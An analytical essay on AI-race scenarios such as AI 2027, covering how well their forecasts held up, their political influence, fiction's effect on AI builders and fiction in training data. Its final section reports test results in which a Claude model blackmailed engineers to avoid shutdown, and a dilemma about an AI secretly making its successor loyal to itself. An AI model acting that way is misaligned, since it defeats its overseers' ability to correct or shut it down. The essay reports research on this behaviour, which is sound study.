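The year in the title of *AI 2027* was roughly its authors' mode, the year they thought AGI was most likely to arrive, and not a firm prediction. Their medians, the years by which they thought AGI as likely as not to have arrived, were later. For example, if a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the rest thinly over later years, the mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total first passes 50%. Lifland's median for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers was 2030, three years later than in the story.

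In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of the story was taking about 18 months. When they averaged individual predictions instead of groups of them, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%. They calculated that if the 65% pace continued, the leap from fully automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, rather than during 2027 as in the story.

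The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have since moved in both directions. They got later during 2025, and Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that even Kokotajlo now doubted AGI would arrive this decade. But Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier again in early 2026, according to FutureSearch (2026). FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had originally expected slower progress than they did and found the scenario far-fetched, but a year later it thought many of the predictions were uncomfortably close to reality. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in the middle of the year, made the forecasts slightly earlier still, so Marcus's announcement is out of date.

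Some of the forecasts about the race itself have been less accurate. The table compares them with what had happened by early December 2026. The figure for OpenAI's revenue comes from *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a review of another set of forecasts.

| In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|
| One American company leads, with the others 3 to 9 months behind | Several American companies were close together at the start of 2026 |
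| China's best company is about six months behind in mid-2026 | China's best downloadable model was about three months behind the best public closed models in December, by Raschka's calculation |
| China brings its AI research together around one company in mid-2026 | There is no public sign of this |
| The leading company earns $35 billion in 2026 | OpenAI was earning at a rate of more than $25 billion a year in spring |
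| An AI programs better than any human in March 2027 | Not yet due |

The comparison with China is rough, because companies on both sides may have better unreleased models. Still, the real race seems to have more competitors, smaller gaps and less control by the Chinese state than the fictional one.

In July 2027 of the AI 2027 scenario, the American companies trailing OpenBrain demand regulation to slow it down. Kokotajlo had worked out in an earlier, unpublished scenario that companies gain a reason to worry publicly about safety when they fall behind. The proposals of November 2026 don't fit this pattern very well, since they came from OpenAI and Anthropic, both at or near the front.

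### Prediction or fiction?

Kokotajlo told Sun that most fiction is dangerous to learn from because its writers want to entertain people or prove a point, not represent reality, whereas he was trying to guess what would happen. He has some credibility as a forecaster. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published a scenario called "What 2026 Looks Like", which got a good deal wrong but correctly predicted that America would restrict chip exports and that companies would spend $100 million on training a single model.

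A story that tries to be accurate may still be wrong, but it is easier to check. Nobody can measure whether real progress is at 65% of the pace in *Colossus*. Kokotajlo also thinks published dates help people tell real experts from those who are only confident, because people who were wrong can't later deny it. This works only if readers go back and check, and many more people have probably read the scenario than the grading of its predictions.

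His other argument is that writing a scenario exposes consequences that people overlook. His favourite example came up in a war game, when some players asked their very capable AIs to invent a reliable lie detector. The American and Chinese presidents could then sign a treaty and test each other's leaders every day on whether anyone was breaking it or considering it. A government could hardly cheat unless its leaders didn't know. But the American president also used the machine to test the loyalty of his own officials. Many failed, and a coup and a countercoup followed.

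A working lie detector could provide the trust that rivals in a stag hunt lack, and a diplomat would benefit from having considered that possibility in advance. But the idea came from a war game in which several people were looking for ways to win, and the team learned from it before anyone read the scenario. The example is a good reason to play war games, but weaker evidence that people learn much from reading someone else's scenario.

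Some critics object that scenarios like *AI 2027* make disaster seem inevitable, hide what people could still do to prevent it, and may be self-fulfilling. *AI 2027* says in a footnote that it was written in the hope that the events it describes never happen. That makes the intent clear, but a reader in government could still come away wanting to race.

### The objection from detail

Each detail in a scenario makes it more vivid and less likely. Suppose a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that the whole story comes true is

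0.8<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.107, or about 11%.

This calculation doesn't require the steps to be independent, because each 80% is the chance of a step given that the earlier ones have happened. With twenty steps, the chance that all of them happen falls to about 1%. *AI 2027* has many more than twenty steps and expresses far less than 80% confidence in some of them. It says that AI might improve up to five times faster or slower in 2027 than it describes.

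Kokotajlo accepts this point. He told Sun that the chance of exactly this scenario happening is extremely small, and that it is one branch of a tree of possible futures. Lifland adds, in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific possibilities are still worth working through, even unlikely ones.

Their reply is right up to a point. In the ten-step example, events depart from the story 89% of the time, but some of those other futures may end the same way. For instance, China might never steal Agent-2, and OpenBrain could still lose control of Agent-4. If a third of the other futures end in the same disaster, the total chance of that disaster is 0.11 + 0.89 × ⅓, or about 40%. If almost none do, it stays close to 11%. So the objection shows that the plot is unlikely to come true, but not that AI is unlikely to kill everyone.

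A single scenario can't supply the missing number, however, because estimating it requires knowing what happens on the other branches, and readers have been given only one or two. The two endings may even mislead people into thinking disaster and success are equally likely. Kokotajlo hoped others would write the other branches, but a contest for alternative scenarios attracted only about 15 entries, most of them poor. In January 2026 his group published a new branch in which three American companies are a month apart, which is closer to how the race then looked.

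The scenario also contains many numbers, such as 200,000 copies of one AI working at 30 times human speed. Jon Lindsay, writing for Perry World House, calls this an illusion of precision that suits companies and officials with something to sell. He is right that an exact number can make a guess look like a measurement, though he goes much too far when he puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at about zero.

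### What JD Vance took from it

Vice-President JD Vance told Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist, that he had read *AI 2027*, in which Vance wins the 2028 presidential election. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said that he didn't know, and that if America paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

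One critic took this answer as proof that the scenario had failed. The critic argued that so much of the text is an exciting story about spies and a Chinese rival that readers remember the rivalry and forget the warning about control. The critic also complained that only American AI turns out well, which makes safety and an American victory look like the same thing. Another reader thought the critic was being unfair. Washington had treated new technologies as contests with China for a decade, this reader argued, so getting a vice-president not to dismiss a pause outright was a remarkable success for a piece of writing.

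The plot partly supports both of them. Vance's fear that China would not pause is almost the reverse of the race ending, in which China begs for a pause and America refuses. If he took that fear from the scenario, he probably got it from the earlier chapters, where China steals Agent-2 and America's lead is only two months, so every safety measure looks too slow. But in the slowdown ending, America is careful and stays in front, which a politician could easily read as advice to get far enough ahead before slowing down.

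Nobody asked Vance about a pause before he read the scenario, so the interview can't show whether the scenario changed his mind. His answer does show that he had considered both dangers, and it suggests that he objects mainly to the US pausing alone. If so, he may be less interested in another story about disaster than in a believable way to check what China is doing.

There is little sign that the scenario changed policy. Reagan's question about *WarGames* led to a review, but neither Axios nor Gizmodo connects Vance's reading with any decision. Marcus thinks many of the scenario's ideas turned up in Washington's talking points, and he complains that it is practically marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic because it makes AGI look imminent. He also reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry when Kokotajlo moved his forecast later. This is a drawback of putting a year in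 the title, because an official who remembers only "2027" may feel cheated when the date slips, and may then ignore the danger as well.

### Three other scenarios

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness" in 2024, which is more of an argument than a story. He extended the trend lines of AI progress and concluded that by 2027 AI could do the work of an AI researcher. He expected this to lead to superintelligence and a "decisive and overwhelming military advantage" (quoted by Perry World House), essentially a decisive strategic advantage. He also expected the American government to start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In mid-2026, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* found that the security agencies were getting more involved but that no such project existed. It counted both forecasts as still open.

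Citrini Research's "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" is about office workers who lose their jobs to AI. It caused stocks to dip, according to Gizmodo's *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral*. Gizmodo doesn't say which stocks fell, by how much, or how it knows that the story was responsible. Investors might have been selling for other reasons. Better evidence would come from comparing the share prices of companies that the story portrayed as at risk with those of similar companies that it didn't, in the hours after people began sharing it.

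Such a story could move a market because a trader who thinks it is nonsense may still sell if other traders seem likely to believe it. The fall in prices then makes the story look more credible. A similar self-fulfilling expectation could start an AI race, but a government would have to find money, chips and engineers, while a trader can sell in seconds and buy the shares back the next day. A fall in share prices is therefore poor evidence that a scenario could start a race.

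*Europe 2031* is about an AI race that Europe is losing. Its main character, Florence Dubois, is a 28-year-old official at the European Commission who visits San Francisco and begins to suspect that her colleagues are badly underestimating AI. Her friend Christian Voss, who runs a start-up there, texts her about each new model. When she passes on the news in Brussels, people listen politely and change the subject. In the end, the United States and China control the technology, and Europe can't defend itself or pay for its public services.

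Eight AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors wrote *Europe 2031*. Unlike Kokotajlo, they openly present their story as a call for Europe to take up an ambitious political programme. The early chapters describe real events, including DeepSeek's release of R1 and the Paris summit of February 2025, with the characters Dubois and Voss added. Like the endnotes in *Ghost Fleet*, these facts may lead readers to trust the invented chapters more than they should.

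Members of the European Parliament have read *Europe 2031*, and it has informed unofficial talks between British and German diplomats, according to a *Guardian* report that Gizmodo cites. The *Guardian* also thought it had contributed to a "feverish discussion" of Europe's technological independence around the G7 talks. That is better evidence of political attention than exists for most fiction. But *Europe 2031* joined an argument that had been going on for over a year, since European leaders were already talking about independence after Vance's hostile speeches in early 2025, as the story itself describes.

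*Europe 2031* and the race ending of *AI 2027* have nearly opposite lessons. In *AI 2027*, the leading country should have stopped racing, while in *Europe 2031*, Europe suffers because it never properly entered the race. A European politician who read both could reasonably conclude both that the race is deadly and that Europe must join it.

Gizmodo's writer, who once published a book of hypothetical scenarios, thinks such scenarios are bad for the world. In his view, scenario writers pick an apocalypse and work backwards, inventing whatever steps they need, and readers treat the result as a prediction even when the writer tells them not to. *AI 2027* says its race ending was written forwards, with no particular ending in mind. His description fits the slowdown ending better, since that one was written to reach an outcome chosen in advance.

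### Experiments with scenarios

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested whether a short reading would change the minds of people who know a lot about AI. He surveyed 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students and randomly gave each of them one of four texts: an extract from "Situational Awareness", an explanation of AI risk by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older essay by Bill Joy about several dangerous technologies, or a *Wired* article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Before and after reading, they rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

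People became slightly more worried, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and the texts had similar effects. Readers found Russell's explanation the most convincing. One reader complained that predicting huge improvements within a fixed number of years was the kind of reasoning that had misled earlier futurists.

The experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text if they were evenly divided. People's answers to the statement about overstated risks typically varied by about 1.2 points on a five-point scale. With groups that small, comparing the answers people gave after reading would reliably detect only a difference of about one point or more. Field measured how much each person's answer changed, which helps, but the experiment could still have missed a shift of a quarter of a point.

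The extract also took less than five minutes to read, and many of these people had presumably thought about AI for years. A vice-president who reads a whole scenario might react differently. None of the nine statements was about China or a race, so the survey can't show whether "Situational Awareness" made anyone more eager to win one.

A much larger study suggests that a scenario can have a bigger effect when people put themselves in it. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write a story about how an event would affect their own lives. They tested it with 1,007 people on cuts to science funding and with 894 on a cyberattack against satellites. Neither subject concerns AI risk. Some participants wrote a personal story, some read a story by an expert, and the rest used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting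 a celebrity.

The table gives the advantage of writing a personal story, in standard deviations. One standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average.

| What changed | Compared with reading an expert's story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| How close a satellite attack felt | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Support for protecting satellites | 0.54 | 0.67 |
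| How close the funding cuts felt | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Support for science funding | 0.16 | 0.10, could be zero |

Personal stories made both problems feel closer, but only the satellite stories clearly changed what people wanted the government to do. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this may be because science funding divides people more. The stories also tended to have larger effects on people who knew little about the subject. They had almost no effect on support among people already familiar with science funding, which may help explain why Field's experts barely changed their views.

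*AI 2027* is more like the expert's story, since its readers don't write it and aren't in it. Subtracting the first column from the second roughly shows the effect of reading such a story. The satellite story, which came from a NATO workshop, made an attack feel closer by about 0.5 standard deviations, but it raised support for protecting satellites by only about 0.13, which could easily be chance. As with the robot film, people could picture the problem better but didn't clearly want anything different. If *AI 2027* works the same way, most of its readers will find a disaster easier to imagine but will keep roughly the same policy views.

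Comparing the two endings of *AI 2027* would make a good experiment, because the text is the same until the committee votes. Researchers could give some people the race ending, some the slowdown ending and some an unrelated story, then ask them all whether America should accept a pause that China offers. They should ask separately whether America should pause alone, since someone who shares Vance's doubts might say yes to the first question and no to the second.

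## What AI researchers and founders take from fiction

The AI experts in Field's survey barely changed their minds after five minutes with a scenario, but some people in AI have been taking in science fiction for much of their lives. The Canadian computer scientist Hector Levesque has described the aim of AI as getting real computers to act like the ones in films. McCarty (2022), in *AI & SF?*, considered whether Levesque was joking and decided that he seemed quite serious.

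A few founders and senior researchers make many of the important decisions about AI, so fiction that influences them could affect an AI race without changing public opinion. They might take a goal from a novel, such as building a friendly machine, or a fear of what could go wrong. They might also come to believe that a rival is about to build advanced AI first. Robot stories contain plenty of goals and fears, but we would expect the belief in a rival to come from race stories in particular.

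### What researchers read

Dillon (2022), in *Tell me what you read (or watch)*, warns that claims of fiction's direct influence on technology are very rare and often turn out to be doubtful. Dillon recounts two cases. Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, when he was a young air force officer, not in a story, as people often say. One of his novels did inspire the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who tried for six months at an American national laboratory to design a pulley that would haul things into space, but failed.

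Sarah Dillon, a professor of literature at Cambridge, and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed 20 practising AI researchers in the United Kingdom about what they read for pleasure. Their paper, *What AI researchers read*, presents the interviews as a pilot study and combines them with earlier evidence. It describes six areas in which literature plays a role: research focus, career choice, community formation, communication, ethical thinking and imagining future societies.

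Fiction had a modest influence on research itself. One researcher's team was working on network technology when William Gibson's *Neuromancer* came out. The novel made them think about a cooler interface, though it didn't give them their ideas. Another researcher, who studied how computers can respond to emotion, said Agatha Christie had improved her understanding of human behaviour.

Fiction seems to have influenced some people's choice of career. One researcher said Isaac Asimov's robot stories were a key reason for wanting to specialise in cognitive robotics and become a real Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist in them. *Science Fiction in the Lives of Scientists and Engineers*, an interview study of other fields, also found that science fiction can influence careers. But one interviewee said it "kept me interested in science and astronomy", which suggests that the interest came first.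 Stanway (2022), in *Evidencing the Interaction Between Science Fiction Enthusiasm and Career Aspirations*, notes that the link was well known among astronomers too, but mostly from anecdotes, and surveyed British astronomers to measure it.

A novel that brings someone into AI may have no effect on how they behave there, since an Asimov fan could join a careful laboratory or a reckless one.

Several researchers talked about films because the public does. They had to know *The Terminator* to explain why it was a poor guide to their work. A researcher who often mentions a film may therefore be trying to counter its influence.

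For ethical questions, the researchers drew on much more than stories about robots. One found the Russian director Andrei Tarkovsky's films useful for thinking about minds, and another thought Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* had helped develop an ethical self-consciousness. When they imagined the societies their research might produce, they mostly turned to science fiction, including Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars novels and Iain M. Banks's Culture series, in which people live in great comfort alongside vastly intelligent machines. One model for a future without work was the Bloomsbury group, the writers and artists around Virginia Woolf.

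Shared reading also unites people in the field. A major British AI centre has named two of its common areas after Asimov and Banks, and one researcher took this as a hint that she should read them. Dillon worries that such hints could put off people who don't know the books, especially as white British and American men wrote most of the works mentioned. Such a reading list is also unlikely to include Lem's *Peace on Earth*, one of the few novels about an arms treaty between rivals.

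None of the works that Dillon discusses is a race story. But twenty interviews can show that an influence exists without showing how common it is. Suppose one British AI researcher in seven had learned to expect a race from a novel. The chance that a random sample of 20 would include none of them is

(6/7)<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.046, or about 5%.

Even if all 20 interviewees had denied being influenced by fiction, it could still influence up to about a seventh of the field. The interviewees were also British researchers rather than the heads of American companies, who have more say over whether there is a race.

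### Science fiction in research papers

People's memories of what influenced them are unreliable, so it helps to look at what researchers wrote at the time. In *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, Wiscomb (2021) uses the papers of Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, to argue that literature influenced Simon's life and work.

*Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature* (Jordan, Mubin and colleagues, 2018) searched 5,812 papers from the main proceedings of CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers, for six spellings of "science fiction". Only 83 papers, or 1.4%, contained any of them, and 51 of those used the term just once. The mention was trivial in 31 papers, such as a participant's taste in books. Another 31 referred to science fiction in general, and 21, or about one in 280 of all the papers searched, named a particular work or author.

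The 52 relevant papers fell into five themes: theories of design, new ways of controlling computers, changes to the human body, robots and AI, and visions of computing's future. Some researchers borrowed hand gestures from films, because film-makers have to invent gestures that an audience will understand at once. One paper described how John Underkoffler built a real version of the gesture-controlled computer in *Minority Report*. A paper on disagreements between people and machines took its title from the computer's polite refusal in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Minsky had contributed to that film, so some of the ideas researchers took from it may have originally come from a researcher.

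These numbers probably understate fiction's influence. Scientists rarely thank novelists in a paper, and the search would have missed any paper that mentioned *The Terminator* without using the words "science fiction". More than a third of the 83 papers came from 2015 to 2017, which could mean that researchers had become more interested in fiction or more willing to admit it. The conference is also about interfaces, so researchers can easily borrow ideas from films but have little reason to discuss an AI race between countries.

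### What founders say

Elon Musk used science fiction to describe his hopes and fears for AI when he testified in April 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had helped to found in 2015. "We don't want to have a Terminator outcome," he told the jury, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony*. He wanted a future like *Star Trek* instead, though neither story is about an AI race.

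Musk, however, named an insult rather than a film as the reason for OpenAI, Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. Musk said that in 2015 he had argued about AI with Google co-founder Larry Page, who expected it to bring utopia. Musk thought Page wasn't taking the dangers seriously, and Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. Musk and Sam Altman had also spent weeks discussing their fear that profit-seeking giants, above all Google, would control AI.

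By Musk's account, that belief in rivalry came from quarrelling with the rival. The quarrel might have worried him less if he had never seen *The Terminator*, but nobody can test that. The case shows how fear of AI can add a competitor to a race, because someone who thinks AI could kill everyone, and that the leading company doesn't care, has a reason to start another company.

There are good reasons to be sceptical of Musk's account. He was describing a private conversation from more than ten years earlier, in a lawsuit seeking over $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft. He argued that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, so saying he had founded it to protect humanity helped his case. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk had lost a power struggle and now ran a competing company. The films were also a quick way to explain AI risk to nine jurors, and Musk may have mentioned them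 more because he thought the jurors had seen them than because they had influenced him.

In the film *Artificial*, Musk leaves OpenAI because slow progress may let competitors get there first. In Roytburg's account, he wanted majority control and the job of chief executive, and left in 2018 after a struggle with Altman. Both could be true, but the film-makers chose the reason that better suits a race story.

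Other founders have named favourite novels less formally. The science magazine Nautilus lists Robert Heinlein's *Stranger in a Strange Land* for Bill Gates, Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash* for Sergey Brin and Banks's Culture books for Jeff Bezos. Musk named three of SpaceX's landing ships after starships in the Culture books, as a tribute to the books for helping to interest him in space. None of these books is about a race to build AI. Brin does want Google to win such a race, but the competition Google faces is enough to explain that.

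Mentioning a favourite novel is easy and makes a founder's business sound visionary, but it is hard to tell what the founder took from the book. Musk once called himself a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks described, but Big Think points out that Banks's utopia banishes billionaires to the most backward corners of the galaxy. If Musk can admire the Culture novels without accepting that part, another founder could read *Colossus* and conclude only that America should build its machine first. JD Vance's response to *AI 2027* was similarly selective.

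Yudkowsky has admitted that he once argued about a Vernor Vinge character as if the man had been real. The admission makes him look slightly foolish, so he had little reason to invent it. It shows that fiction can influence the reasoning of someone who has thought hard about keeping it out. But the argument was about brain implants, not rival laboratories. According to Dillon, Vinge's novella *True Names* also influenced what people working on virtual reality wanted to build.

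In the cases above, researchers and founders took goals, fears, names and a style of interface from fiction, but their belief in rivalry came from real competitors. Founders give many interviews, so one may well have credited a story about an AI race elsewhere.

### *AI 2027* inside the companies

*AI 2027* is probably the race story most likely to influence AI builders, because it is about them. In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo says he worries that AI companies will use the story in their pitches to investors, raise more money and go faster. He also expects them to cite it when they want to cut corners on safety, and to point to China or another company that supposedly doesn't care. He says this keeps him awake at night a bit.

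He defends the scenario by arguing that the companies would find some other excuse without it. He compares keeping quiet to saying nothing on a bus heading for a cliff, in case the driver hits the accelerator. The comparison works less well if only the driver is listening, because it depends on passengers who can make the driver brake.

Kokotajlo calls it an open secret that many people at AI companies already expect something like *AI 2027* to happen and are too busy building it to write about it. As a former OpenAI employee, he is in a good position to know what his colleagues thought, but this is his impression and not a survey. If he is right, the scenario can't have changed their expectations much, and it may have mattered more as a text they could show to other people.

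### Stories in the training data

Fiction could also influence AI without first persuading any human. Language models learn from huge collections of text, including science fiction. If most of the AIs in that text lie and fight for survival, a model that has been told it is an AI might imitate them. The expectation would then be self-fulfilling, and people who wrote stories as warnings would have helped cause what they feared.

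Anthropic thinks science fiction has influenced its own models too. In invented test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed engineers up to 96% of the time to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. Its safety training was almost entirely ordinary chat, which didn't prepare it to act on its own with software tools. They think it therefore treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on the fiction it had read.

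They offer two main pieces of evidence. A related model, Claude Sonnet 4, behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it were no longer playing the character Anthropic had trained. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. A large set of these stories, combined with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

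This supports the idea that stories can change a model's behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that hostile stories caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a version for general readers, attributes the blackmail to the model's early training and the failure of later training to correct it, without singling out science fiction. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil", which could include essays and safety research as well as novels.

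A more direct test is to change the text a model is trained on from the start. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four small models on different text and gave them thousands of dilemmas, each with a good option and a misaligned one. In one dilemma, based on *AI 2027*, the model had to choose whether to secretly make its successor loyal to itself. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option, before and after the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In the test after that training, the researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

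| What the model read | Before later training | After later training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 34% |
| The same, with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 21% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 9% |

Training text about AI clearly affects models, but documents about misaligned AIs didn't always make them worse. After later training, the model trained on extra documents of this kind did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because bad behaviour is easier to correct once a model represents it clearly. When the researchers added the documents only near the end of the early training, the model stayed worse, at 42% or 43%.

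The experiment also can't isolate the effect of fiction, since the researchers removed news and research about AI along with the stories. Adding only fiction about good AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, worked much less well than adding documents about specific dilemmas. Much of the text in a story is scenery and plot, and these stories had little to do with the test questions.

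A race story in the training data might make a chatbot more likely to tell an official that China will cut corners, but these tests did not involve races. They measured how a model behaves, not what it predicts rivals will do.

In mid-2025, almost a year before Anthropic's post, Sun asked Kokotajlo whether models that read *AI 2027* might learn that taking over is what AIs do. He replied that a company whose AI would take over because of a story had built it badly. If raccoons are living in the machinery of a moon rocket, he said, you should take them out, but you still shouldn't get on the rocket. Anthropic's own diagnosis supports him, because the model fell back on stories only where its safety training had left a gap, and deleting the stories would not fill that gap.
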